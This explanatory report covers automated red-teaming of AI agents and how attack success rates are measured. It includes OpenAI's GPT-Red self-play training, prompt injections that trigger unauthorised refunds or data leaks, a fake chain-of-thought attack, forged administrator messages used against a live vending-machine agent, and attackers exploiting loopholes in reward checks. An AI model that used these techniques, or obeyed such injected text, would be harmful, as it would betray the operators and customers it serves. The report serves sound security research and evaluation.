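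Sequential attempts can do better because each response can make the next attempt more likely to work. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the model under attack must keep a four-digit PIN secret. Their attacker, GPT-Red, found the PIN by repeatedly dividing up the range of possible numbers. If each response reveals which half of the range contains the PIN, 14 queries are enough to identify it among 10,000 possibilities. Fourteen different guesses without feedback would find it 0.14% of the time.

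Wallace and colleagues also compared attacks in which the attacker could see earlier responses with attacks in which it could not. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model with fixed parameters and without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. In each task, it had to write a low-priority message, such as a user's, that made a GPT-5-series model break an instruction from its system or developer. The share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded rose with the number of queries under both methods. For the same number of queries, this share was higher when the attacker could see earlier responses, especially when it had many queries.

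### Searches that reward variety

An attacker model that has found one successful trick may keep repeating it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes earlier automated attackers as often reusing known strategies or producing novel attacks that did not work. Fifty versions of one injection may all exploit the same weakness, in which case a developer who fixes it learns nothing about other weaknesses.

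Rainbow Teaming stores its attacks in a grid. One axis might list ten kinds of harm and the other ten styles of attack, which gives 100 cells. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how the search fills the grid. The engine picks a stored prompt and a cell to aim for, and a language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. The engine sends the new prompt to the target, and a preference model compares the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. If the new response is less safe, the new prompt replaces the current one. The engine repeats this process for a set number of rounds.

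Starting from a stored prompt is more efficient than starting from nothing, because an attack that succeeds for one kind of crime may need only small changes to succeed for another.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) also acknowledges the grid's disadvantages. The tester must choose the categories beforehand, and the search will not add one that the tester overlooked. The size of the grid limits the number of prompts, although a single run can produce hundreds. The method needs far more computing power than simpler ones, and it is less likely to find a prompt for one specific behaviour. A company worried only about unauthorised refunds would do better with an attacker model that pursues that goal directly.

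Wei and colleagues write the demand for variety into the search problem itself. Their engine looks for a set of prompts A that maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ · Vⱼ(pᵢ, M(pᵢ)), subject to |A| ≤ N, D(A) ≥ δ and C(A) ≥ γ.

Here pᵢ is a prompt in the set and M(pᵢ) is the target's response to it. Vⱼ is a score from 0 to 1 for how badly the response fails in threat category j, and wⱼ is the weight of that category. The first constraint limits the number of prompts to N. D measures how different the prompts are from one another, and C is the share of categories in which at least one prompt scores above a threshold. With six categories, fifty successful variants of one jailbreak in a single category might give a high total score but a C of only 1/6. The search ends when it reaches the prompt limit or stops gaining much coverage.

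With equal query budgets, their engine found 47 validated vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 12 for human experts, 18 for attack templates and 23 for an earlier automated method. These counts cover only one model and come from the engine's developers, so they are weak evidence about how the methods rank elsewhere.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker model with fixed parameters carries nothing over from earlier searches unless the engine supplies notes from them. Reinforcement learning can make the results of those searches last by changing the parameters. A program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

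The reward determines what such an attacker learns. Padmakumar and colleagues note that many earlier projects used a content-safety classifier as the judge. An attacker trained with this judge might learn only to provoke profanity, because that is enough to earn the reward, even though the classifier can detect other harms. Such classifiers also tend to miss agents' failures, such as leaking data or writing malware.

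Padmakumar and colleagues gave the attacker an explicit goal in plain language for each attempt. A large language model wrote specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request and a scoring guide for the judge. The attacker earned the smallest reward for output that contained no readable attack, slightly more for a properly formatted attack that failed, and the most for a successful attack. The small middle reward encourages the attacker to keep to the format even before it has found an attack that works.

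They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 36,220 such prompts. For the final test, they used goals from garak that the attacker had not seen in training, and judged success with garak's detectors, which had not been used in training either. The trained attackers still did better than the original model. Because the judge was also new, this improvement could not have come merely from exploiting errors in the judge used for training.

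The table compares the five approaches.

| Method | What the engine varies | What it scores | What ends the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probes | Which stored prompt it sends | Signs of failure in each response | The end of the list |
| Token search | Individual tokens | The probability of a compliant answer | Success or a limit on steps |
| Revising attacker model | The whole text, after each response | The judge's rating of the response | Success or a limit on queries |
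| Rainbow Teaming | A stored prompt, rewritten for another cell | Whether the new response is worse than the cell's current one | A set number of rounds |
| Trained attacker | The attacker's parameters in training, then the text it writes | Whether the attack achieves its goal | The end of training, then a limit on queries or time |

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, combines a trained attacker with sequential queries. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with roughly as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections and was trained less on jailbreaks.

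The training method is self-play, in which the attacker and several defenders train against each other. The defenders' parameters change during this phase, unlike those of a target model in an ordinary red-team test. Most of the training environments are adapted from tasks OpenAI already used to train its models, such as browsing the web, reading emails and calendars, and editing code. With the refund assistant as a hypothetical environment, one round would go as follows:

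1. The engine chooses an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders. Here a customer has written about a blocked payment, and the defender plays the assistant.
2. It chooses an insertion point and a goal. GPT-Red may alter one tool response or a few files without special privileges. In this round it may rewrite the body of the customer's email, and its goal is an unauthorised refund. It usually sees the latest user message and the original text at the insertion point.
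3. GPT-Red writes a draft attack to a file and sends it to the defender. It gets back a record of what the defender did, often with the probabilities of the defender's tokens and comments from judges. It can then edit the file and try again, or write code that produces variants. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one final attack. The engine discards the practice runs.
4. Programs and language models check that the final attack is valid. It may have to fit a certain length or format, for example. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
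5. The engine inserts the attack into the email, and the defender continues its work from that point.
6. The engine calculates the two rewards. GPT-Red earns its reward if a valid attack achieved the goal. The defender earns its own by ignoring the injected instruction and completing the customer's original request.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rewards in step 6 are separate because a failed attack does not always mean the defender did well. An assistant that refused to open any email would resist every injection but would be useless to customers. For simpler tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, the two rewards are often exact opposites.

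The validity check denies GPT-Red rewards for attacks that no outsider could carry out. GPT-Red could easily cause a wrong refund by rewriting the company's payment records or changing how the refund tool works, but this would not test whether a malicious email could cause one. If such attacks were rewarded, reinforcement learning would also make them more common. For jailbreaks, the engine also rejects requests that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for something like a translation, as well as attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

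Some loopholes are harder to close. In one task, the defender had instructions never to output certain symbols. An attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this, so some of the successful attacks in training reflect a badly written rule or check.

Training against several defenders also made the attacks more varied. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders that resisted different attacks, it had to find each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine defenders with fixed parameters. The attacks it found for one defender did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that it had tailored them to each defender.

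The attacks became more complex as training went on. Early ones were simple commands to the defender to ignore its instructions. Later, the attacker produced what Wallace and colleagues call a fake chain of thought, planted text that imitates the notes a model writes while reasoning. The defender treats the text as its own earlier conclusion and acts on it.

GPT-Red seems to have found the fake-reasoning attack independently, but people were finding it too, so OpenAI's claim that it is a new discovery needs some qualification. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that a separate team devised a very similar attack at around the same time, for a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found its version before the other team first wrote about theirs, and it has since acknowledged the other work in its paper. People also used fake reasoning in a contest run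 by Dziemian and colleagues, where it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the researchers identified.

### How GPT-Red compares with human attackers

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on a replica of that contest, removing the human-written attack from each scenario and having GPT-Red write a new one. In attacks on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI says that the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

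The human contestants had access fairly similar to GPT-Red's. They saw the conversation up to the point of injection and knew which action they had to make the agent take. They could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the attack as often as they liked before asking for a verdict. GPT-Red's query tool can supply more, including judges' comments and token probabilities. GPT-Red had also trained against other OpenAI models, while the contestants did not know which model they were attacking.

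Effort was much less equal between the contestants and GPT-Red. The contest's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, but spread these over 13 models and chose their own scenarios. GPT-5.1 was available only in the second of the two main waves and received fewer attempts than any other model. GPT-Red, by contrast, was run on every scenario in the test.

It is also unclear what the 13% measures. It cannot be the share of scenarios in which contestants broke GPT-5.1. Dziemian and colleagues kept 109 successful human attacks on GPT-5.1 for their benchmark, with at most nine from any scenario, so contestants must have broken it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or almost a third. The 13% also cannot be the share of all human attempts in the contest that succeeded, because that share was at most 8.5% for every model. Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as an average attack success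 rate, so it may be how often collected human attacks worked when OpenAI ran them again. If so, the comparison is between the average human attack and the best attack GPT-Red could find after many queries.

GPT-Red's lead over humans comes partly from repeated queries, which an ordinary model such as GPT-5.5 can also make, and partly from its training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans on average when it wrote one attack without access to the defender, and much better once it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries, and it tended to use more. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not.

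### Data theft and a vending machine

A second test compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 under more equal conditions. Both tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios held out of GPT-Red's training. The agent was OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, running on GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker could switch between the scenarios in any order and apply what it had learned from earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times and counted successes against the number of tokens it had used.

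GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Because both attackers used the same tools, this comparison is better evidence for the value of the training than the comparison with humans. But the test was small, with ten tasks that OpenAI designed itself and three runs for each attacker.

In a test on a live system, GPT-Red attacked Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well agents do real-world jobs, built Vendy to talk to customers on Slack, track stock, set prices and order products. The attack had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, to get Vendy to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

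GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation that showed which tools the agent called. It then sent its attack to the real agent and achieved all three goals. The attack relied on forged details that made a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI says it disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards are being tested.

This test shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent with real tools, but one agent is too few to estimate how often such attacks would work. An outside attacker would have to build a comparable simulation or practise on the real machine, where repeated failures might attract attention.

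All these results come from OpenAI's tests of its own system. The company used GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6, so it has an interest in presenting GPT-Red as a strong attacker. OpenAI does not plan to release GPT-Red, which keeps a capable attack tool away from criminals but also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results look very promising but human expertise will remain very important.

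GPT-Red is poor at attacks that develop over a conversation, which human attackers manage easily, and it is not yet very good at using images. People still find attacks that it misses. OpenAI sometimes gives it one of those attacks and has it search for variants to learn how many of them work.

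## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. It depends on the model, but also on how the testers judged success, what they counted as one try and how long they kept searching. Two tests of the same model can therefore give very different rates even if neither contains a mistake.

Researchers often don't state these choices. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only five of the 76 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

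### How a judge decides

A program can check some outcomes exactly, such as whether a fraudulent payment went through or whether the refund assistant's log shows a refund to the attacker's account. Dziemian and colleagues used rule-based checks like these in most scenarios of their public competition.

A log of the agent's actions may not show what happened. The payment system might reject the refund, or the agent might issue it through a script that the rule does not cover. Checking the system's state avoids both errors. The engine saves a copy of the test accounts before the attack and compares it with the accounts afterwards. It must then restore the accounts, or a refund from one attempt could count as a success in the next.

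Exact rules work less well on free text. A common rule searches a response for phrases typical of a refusal and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model responds to a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. The response contains no refusal phrase, so the rule counts it as a success. Searching for harmful phrases instead can also count refusals as successes. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which the software reported many jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

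Model judges assess the whole response. Some are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text, and others are general language models given scoring instructions. In the competition, a model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack passed only if every score was above 7. Dziemian and colleagues based this threshold on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. They removed the attacker's text from the judge's transcript so that it could not also manipulate the judge directly.

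Researchers usually check model judges against people, who also need a definition of success. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what the request asked and producing something that could cause harm. Instructions for making a weapon may do what was asked even if they would not work. Under Wan and colleagues' guideline, such instructions counted as a success, but fake news counted only if harm was plausible. People also need relevant knowledge to judge responses. Someone who can program may know whether code would work, yet accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

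### How often model judges are wrong

Wan and colleagues compared eight judges on the same 1,040 responses. They collected the responses by attacking two small models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 520 harmful requests each, using the token search of Zou and colleagues. One of the researchers labelled all the responses and found 48 successes, a rate of 4.6%. The table shows results calculated from the published counts for the refusal-phrase rule and three classifiers.

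| Judge | Responses flagged | Flags that matched the human label | Successes missed | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 7 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 3 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 21 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 35 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's attack success rate is only one percentage point above the rate from human labels, but fewer than a quarter of its flags matched those labels. The two rates are close because its false flags happened to offset the successes it missed. A developer who used its flags to decide what to repair would have spent much of the time reading refusals.

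The choice of judge also affected which model looked safer. The human labels showed no clear difference, with success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged Llama-3's refusals to requests about bombs and weapons. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The classifier missed many of Llama-3's responses to requests for misinformation.

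Even the cutoff on a scoring scale can change the attack success rate. One model judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

The judge that agreed best with the human labels was GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no answer. But all the labels came from one person, so Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not the truth. Some disagreements also reflect different definitions of harm. For example, OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successes it missed were responses to misinformation requests.

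*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results on a harder set of responses. People labelled 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The researchers tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. On responses to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one target model and 58% for another. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

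Model judges may be wrong less than half the time in ordinary use, because the set left out every response that the first judge had cleared, and most of those were probably easy cases such as plain refusals. The result still shows that judges share mistakes, so a second model judge may be a poor check on the first one's flags.

Attacks on agents may be easier to judge because agents' actions leave evidence. For *SynChain* (2026), people reviewed the records of 100 attacks on agents without seeing the model judge's decisions. They agreed with the judge on 96 and rejected a success it had reported in the other four. *SynChain* reports a statistical test that found no evidence of systematic disagreement, but with only four disagreements, the test could not have reached the usual level of significance, even though all four went the same way.

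The published agreement figures imply that at most 68 of the 100 attacks failed. The judge therefore wrongly flagged at least 4 in 68 failures as successes, or about 6%. That error rate may be acceptable when many attacks succeed, but it causes serious problems when successes are rare.

### What judge errors do to the count

Suppose an engine makes 10,000 attempts on the refund assistant and 100 of them succeed. The judge flags 95% of the successes, but also 2% of the 9,900 failures. That gives 95 correct flags and 198 false ones, so only about a third of the flags are right. The engine reports a success rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate of 1%.

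In general, let p be the true success rate, s the share of successes that the judge catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Then

reported rate R = s·p + f·(1 − p),

share of flags that are right = s·p / R.

Here s is 0.95 and f is 0.02. If 20% of attempts succeeded instead of 1%, 92% of the same judge's flags would be right. Flags become less trustworthy as a model gets better at resisting attacks, because real successes become rarer while failures still produce false flags. If the judge caught every success but wrongly flagged 6% of failures, as the *SynChain* judge did at best, only about one flag in seven would be right at a true success rate of 1%. According to rough figures in *Agentic Security*, judges that match text patterns catch 90% of successes and wrongly flag 30% of failures. About 3% of such a judge's flags would be right at the same 1% success rate.

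A judge's overall accuracy, such as the 89% that Wei and colleagues report for the detector in their engine, does not reveal this problem. In the refund example, a judge that cleared every response without reading it would be 99% accurate but find nothing, so testers need to know s and f separately.

If they do, they can correct the reported rate by solving the first equation for p:

p = (R − f) / (s − f).

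With the figures above, (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) gives 1%, the true rate. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in f. If the testers believed the judge wrongly flagged 1.5% of failures instead of 2%, they would calculate a true rate of about 1.5%.

The same judge's error rates can also differ between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems on which attacks truly succeed 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports average success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second. The paper also cites a real case in which researchers' judges often misclassified one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other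 models.

In the refund example, people could check all 293 flags, which is far less work than checking all 10,000 responses. That would remove the false flags but not find the five successes that the judge missed. Those five are among the 9,707 cleared responses, so a random sample of a few hundred would probably contain none of them. Testing the judge on a set of known successes is a much easier way to estimate how many it misses, provided that they resemble the ones the engine is likely to find.

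### Attempts and scenarios

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts on a scenario will succeed about 87% of the time. One report could therefore give a rate of 2% and another 87% for the same attacks on the same model.

In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The rate per attempt is more relevant to an attacker who gets one chance at each target, such as someone who sends a single email to each of many companies. The rate per scenario better describes an attacker who can keep trying against one target, if the report includes the number of attempts per scenario.

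The average success rate per attempt does not determine how many scenarios testers will break with repeated attempts, because the chance of success can differ between scenarios. Suppose the average across 100 scenarios is 2% per attempt. If the chance is 2% in every scenario, 100 attempts at each will break about 87 of them. If attacks always work in two scenarios and never in the rest, the average is still 2%, but no number of attempts will break more than two.

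The figures for Opus 4.5 show how uneven the chances of success can be. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on the model. If they had spread these evenly over 37 scenarios, and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios instead of 35%. Their uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

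Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of uneven chances of success by testing 100 harmful requests on two Llama 2 models. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and similar settings. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

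Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make an error. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks as successes, and its errors are independent, 100 attempts on a model that resists every attack have an 87% chance of producing at least one reported success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes many random changes to a request and can use up to 10,000 tries. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

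Reports sometimes mix the two ways of counting. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the documentation of Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that four of them (1.2%) had led to a response worse than a standard refusal. But it had collected five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so a reader cannot work out how often a user who sent one of these prompts would receive a harmful response.

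### Why search budgets matter

The more attempts an engine makes, the more scenarios it is likely to break, so a success rate per scenario means little without the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for token search. The new method succeeded on a request if any of 392 responses was a success, while token search was judged on a single response to the final version of its suffix. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

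Another test sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. With 50 responses to each request at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with a similar budget, and the best reached 88%. The two tests used different judges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of the apparent success of a complicated method may come from repetition. A fair test would compare the method with repeating the plain request the same number of times.

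Testers must also decide what counts toward the attack budget. Participants in the public competition could practise before submitting an attempt for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Counting only submissions would leave out the effort spent on practice. The comparison between GPT-Red and human attackers is hard to interpret partly because their search effort differed so much.

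A curve showing the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries is more useful than a single rate, because readers can look up the result for the number of queries a real attacker could make. For the refund assistant, this might be ten emails before the company blocks the sender. Wallace and colleagues used such a curve to compare attackers with and without access to earlier responses.

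### What finding nothing shows

An attack's success rate can be above zero even if every attempt in a test fails. At a rate of 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail 4.9% of the time. If all 300 fail, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n when all n attempts fail.

Rarer failures need much larger tests. Kaur calculates that a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a tester can establish a limit of 0.57% at best. Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit for one. If one model fails 1% of the time and another fails 0.5% of the time, a test needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

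Kaur argues that the value of a clean result depends on how rare the failure is, while some critics conclude that clean results are almost worthless. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same run is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish those two rates. Kaur works for the research arm of a security company, but the calculation uses standard statistics that anyone can check.

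The limit also assumes that the judge detects every successful attack. If it detects only half of them, the upper limit on the true success rate after 300 attempts without a flag is about 2%, not 1%.

The trials must also be independent, which is rarely true of prompts built from templates. Suppose the 300 emails to the refund assistant consist of 30 templates with ten variants each. If one variant fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by

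1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of variants per template and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated. With m at 10 and ρ at 0.1, the 300 emails carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur notes that this is an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model where the correlation matters.

Adaptive attacks need a different unit. If the engine rewrites each email after reading the assistant's response to the last one, 300 emails form a single campaign, which Kaur counts as one trial because each attempt depends on the earlier ones. A second trial would have to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no notes from the first.

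A failed campaign can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the engine usually breaks unsafe models and rarely breaks acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, which uses invented figures, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the engine instead broke 85% of acceptable models, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely. To estimate these rates, testers can run the engine on a model with a known weakness, which Kaur calls a positive control, and on one that they have good reason to consider acceptable. Few developers publish these rates.

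However many trials are run, the limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way. Three hundred failed attacks in English emails set no limit on the success rate of attacks that use Polish emails or instructions hidden in an attached image. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, but it does not show that they differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

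### The public competition on attacks against agents

Competitions let testers collect attacks from many people who adapt to their targets. In late 2025, Gray Swan AI, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, held the one that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and it published the results in March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) and several AI laboratories helped design or analyse it. The organisers offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people attacked 13 models. The agents in the scenarios used business or household tools, edited code, or operated a computer through its screen.

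Contestants broke every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they broke in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds. Across all models, attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents with tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer and 2.5% against coding agents. More capable models were not reliably safer, since the correlation between success rates and scores on a difficult science test was weak and not statistically significant.

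The organisers tried to make the comparison between models fair by hiding the models' names, giving each contestant a different set of aliases and removing duplicate attacks. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Anthropic, whose models had some of the lowest attack success rates, proposed the competition and advised on its design, but Gray Swan ran it and wrote the paper.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Contestants knew more than most real attackers, but the rates also include failed experiments by inexperienced people, and a better attacker could do more with the same access. The organisers asked for developers' filters to be switched off, so the results apply to the target models rather than the complete systems that customers use.

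After the competition, the researchers took 2,679 successful attacks and ran each against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that attacks on robust models often work on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round.

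Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Another possible reason is that the attacks on Opus 4.5 came only from scenarios in which someone had broken it. If those scenarios were easier in general, the same attacks would succeed more often against other models too. Contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have made transfer look more common.

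Some attacks worked widely with only small changes. One contestant supplied 63 near-identical attacks that used injected text to tell the agent it was inside a simulation and to present a fake control panel. Between them, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

A fixed set of attacks can therefore mislead. A tester who had tried only the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL would have found no attack that worked on Opus 4.5, although contestants had broken it in 13 scenarios. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences and similarly found that fixed attack sets had understated how often an attacker who adapts to the defence would succeed. To estimate what a determined attacker could do, testers need to search for new attacks on each model and each defence.

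CAISI argues that security tests must keep changing because real attackers do. Gray Swan has continued to hold the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. New scenarios and models keep the test current but make success rates from different rounds hard to compare. A lower rate in a later round could mean that the models had improved, the scenarios were harder or the contestants had tried less hard. To separate these explanations, the organisers could reuse some models and scenarios from one round to the next.

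## Which findings count as vulnerabilities?

An attack can succeed by the judge's rule and still leave the developer nothing to fix. Suppose a tester sets the goal of getting the refund assistant to write a rude poem about its employer, and an attack engine achieves it. The log records a success, but the company may reasonably ignore it, while it could not ignore a refund to a thief. Developers and outside researchers who hope for a reward need a way to tell these two kinds of finding apart.

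### From ordinary errors to incidents

An ordinary error is the kind of wrong output people expect from a model with a known error rate. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses a spam filter as an example. Users know that the filter will let some spam through, so a report of one missed email is of little use. Even thousands of missed emails may require only new training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter.

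*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting form, defines four more terms. The table gives shortened definitions, with examples from the hypothetical refund assistant.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects | The assistant follows instructions that it finds in customers' emails |
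| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident (a safety engineer's term) | The assistant sometimes confuses two customers with the same name |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident (a security professional's term) | A planted instruction can trigger a refund to a stranger's account |
| Incident | A real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | The company has paid a thief |

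"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms, covering problems with or without malicious intent, whether or not they have already caused harm. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" have the same definition, word for word, and differ only in which profession commonly uses them. The definitions therefore can't be used to tell hazards from vulnerabilities, but the FLARE-AI form includes a question that can, about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. On that reading, a vulnerability is a flaw an attacker could exploit, and a hazard is one that can do harm without an attacker. A weakness can be both. For example, confusing two customers is a hazard, and it is also a vulnerability if it lets a fraudster open an account in a victim's name.

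Software security has long used a narrower definition. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public catalogue managed by the US non-profit MITRE, covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Many reports of bias in AI systems fall outside this definition, as Cattell and colleagues point out, and even attacks on models are hard to classify under it. An attack that used a copied model to evade ProofPoint's email filter received a CVE entry, while a weakness in Cylance's malware detector did not, although CERT, which coordinates vulnerability reports, published a note about it.

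### Five tests for a finding

Companies and researchers use different combinations of five tests to decide whether a finding deserves attention. Most first ask whether it violates a stated policy or the system's intended use. The answer can differ between a model and the system around it. Cattell and colleagues imagine a language model that may produce hate speech, according to its documentation, inside a system that is documented as using a second model to block it. A prompt that makes the first model produce hate speech is consistent with that model's documentation, but it contradicts the system's documentation if the second model fails to block the output.

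Another test is whether a realistic attacker could cause the failure. A red team should already have settled this in its threat model, but outside reporters often work without one. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered its AI products until October 2025, take account of what an attacker needs beforehand, such as a victim's ID or access to the victim's device, and how likely the victim is to notice. An evasion of the fraud classifier that requires an older account would fail this test.

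Developers also want to reproduce the failure, which can be difficult with a language model. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes reports that staff could not reproduce despite clear explanations and screen recordings. Closely related models may respond differently, and a change in tuning can make a problem disappear and later return. After several failed tries, staff cannot tell whether the report is wrong, they are making a mistake, or the attack rarely works. An attack with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

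The failure must also have a consequence. Under its abuse rules, Google based rewards on both the probability of an attack and its impact. Rewards ranged from a credit or $100 to $13,337. Impact included privacy violations, financial loss and the number of users at risk. The rules excluded harm that people could already do with other tools, such as getting a model to give a dangerous answer that is available online.

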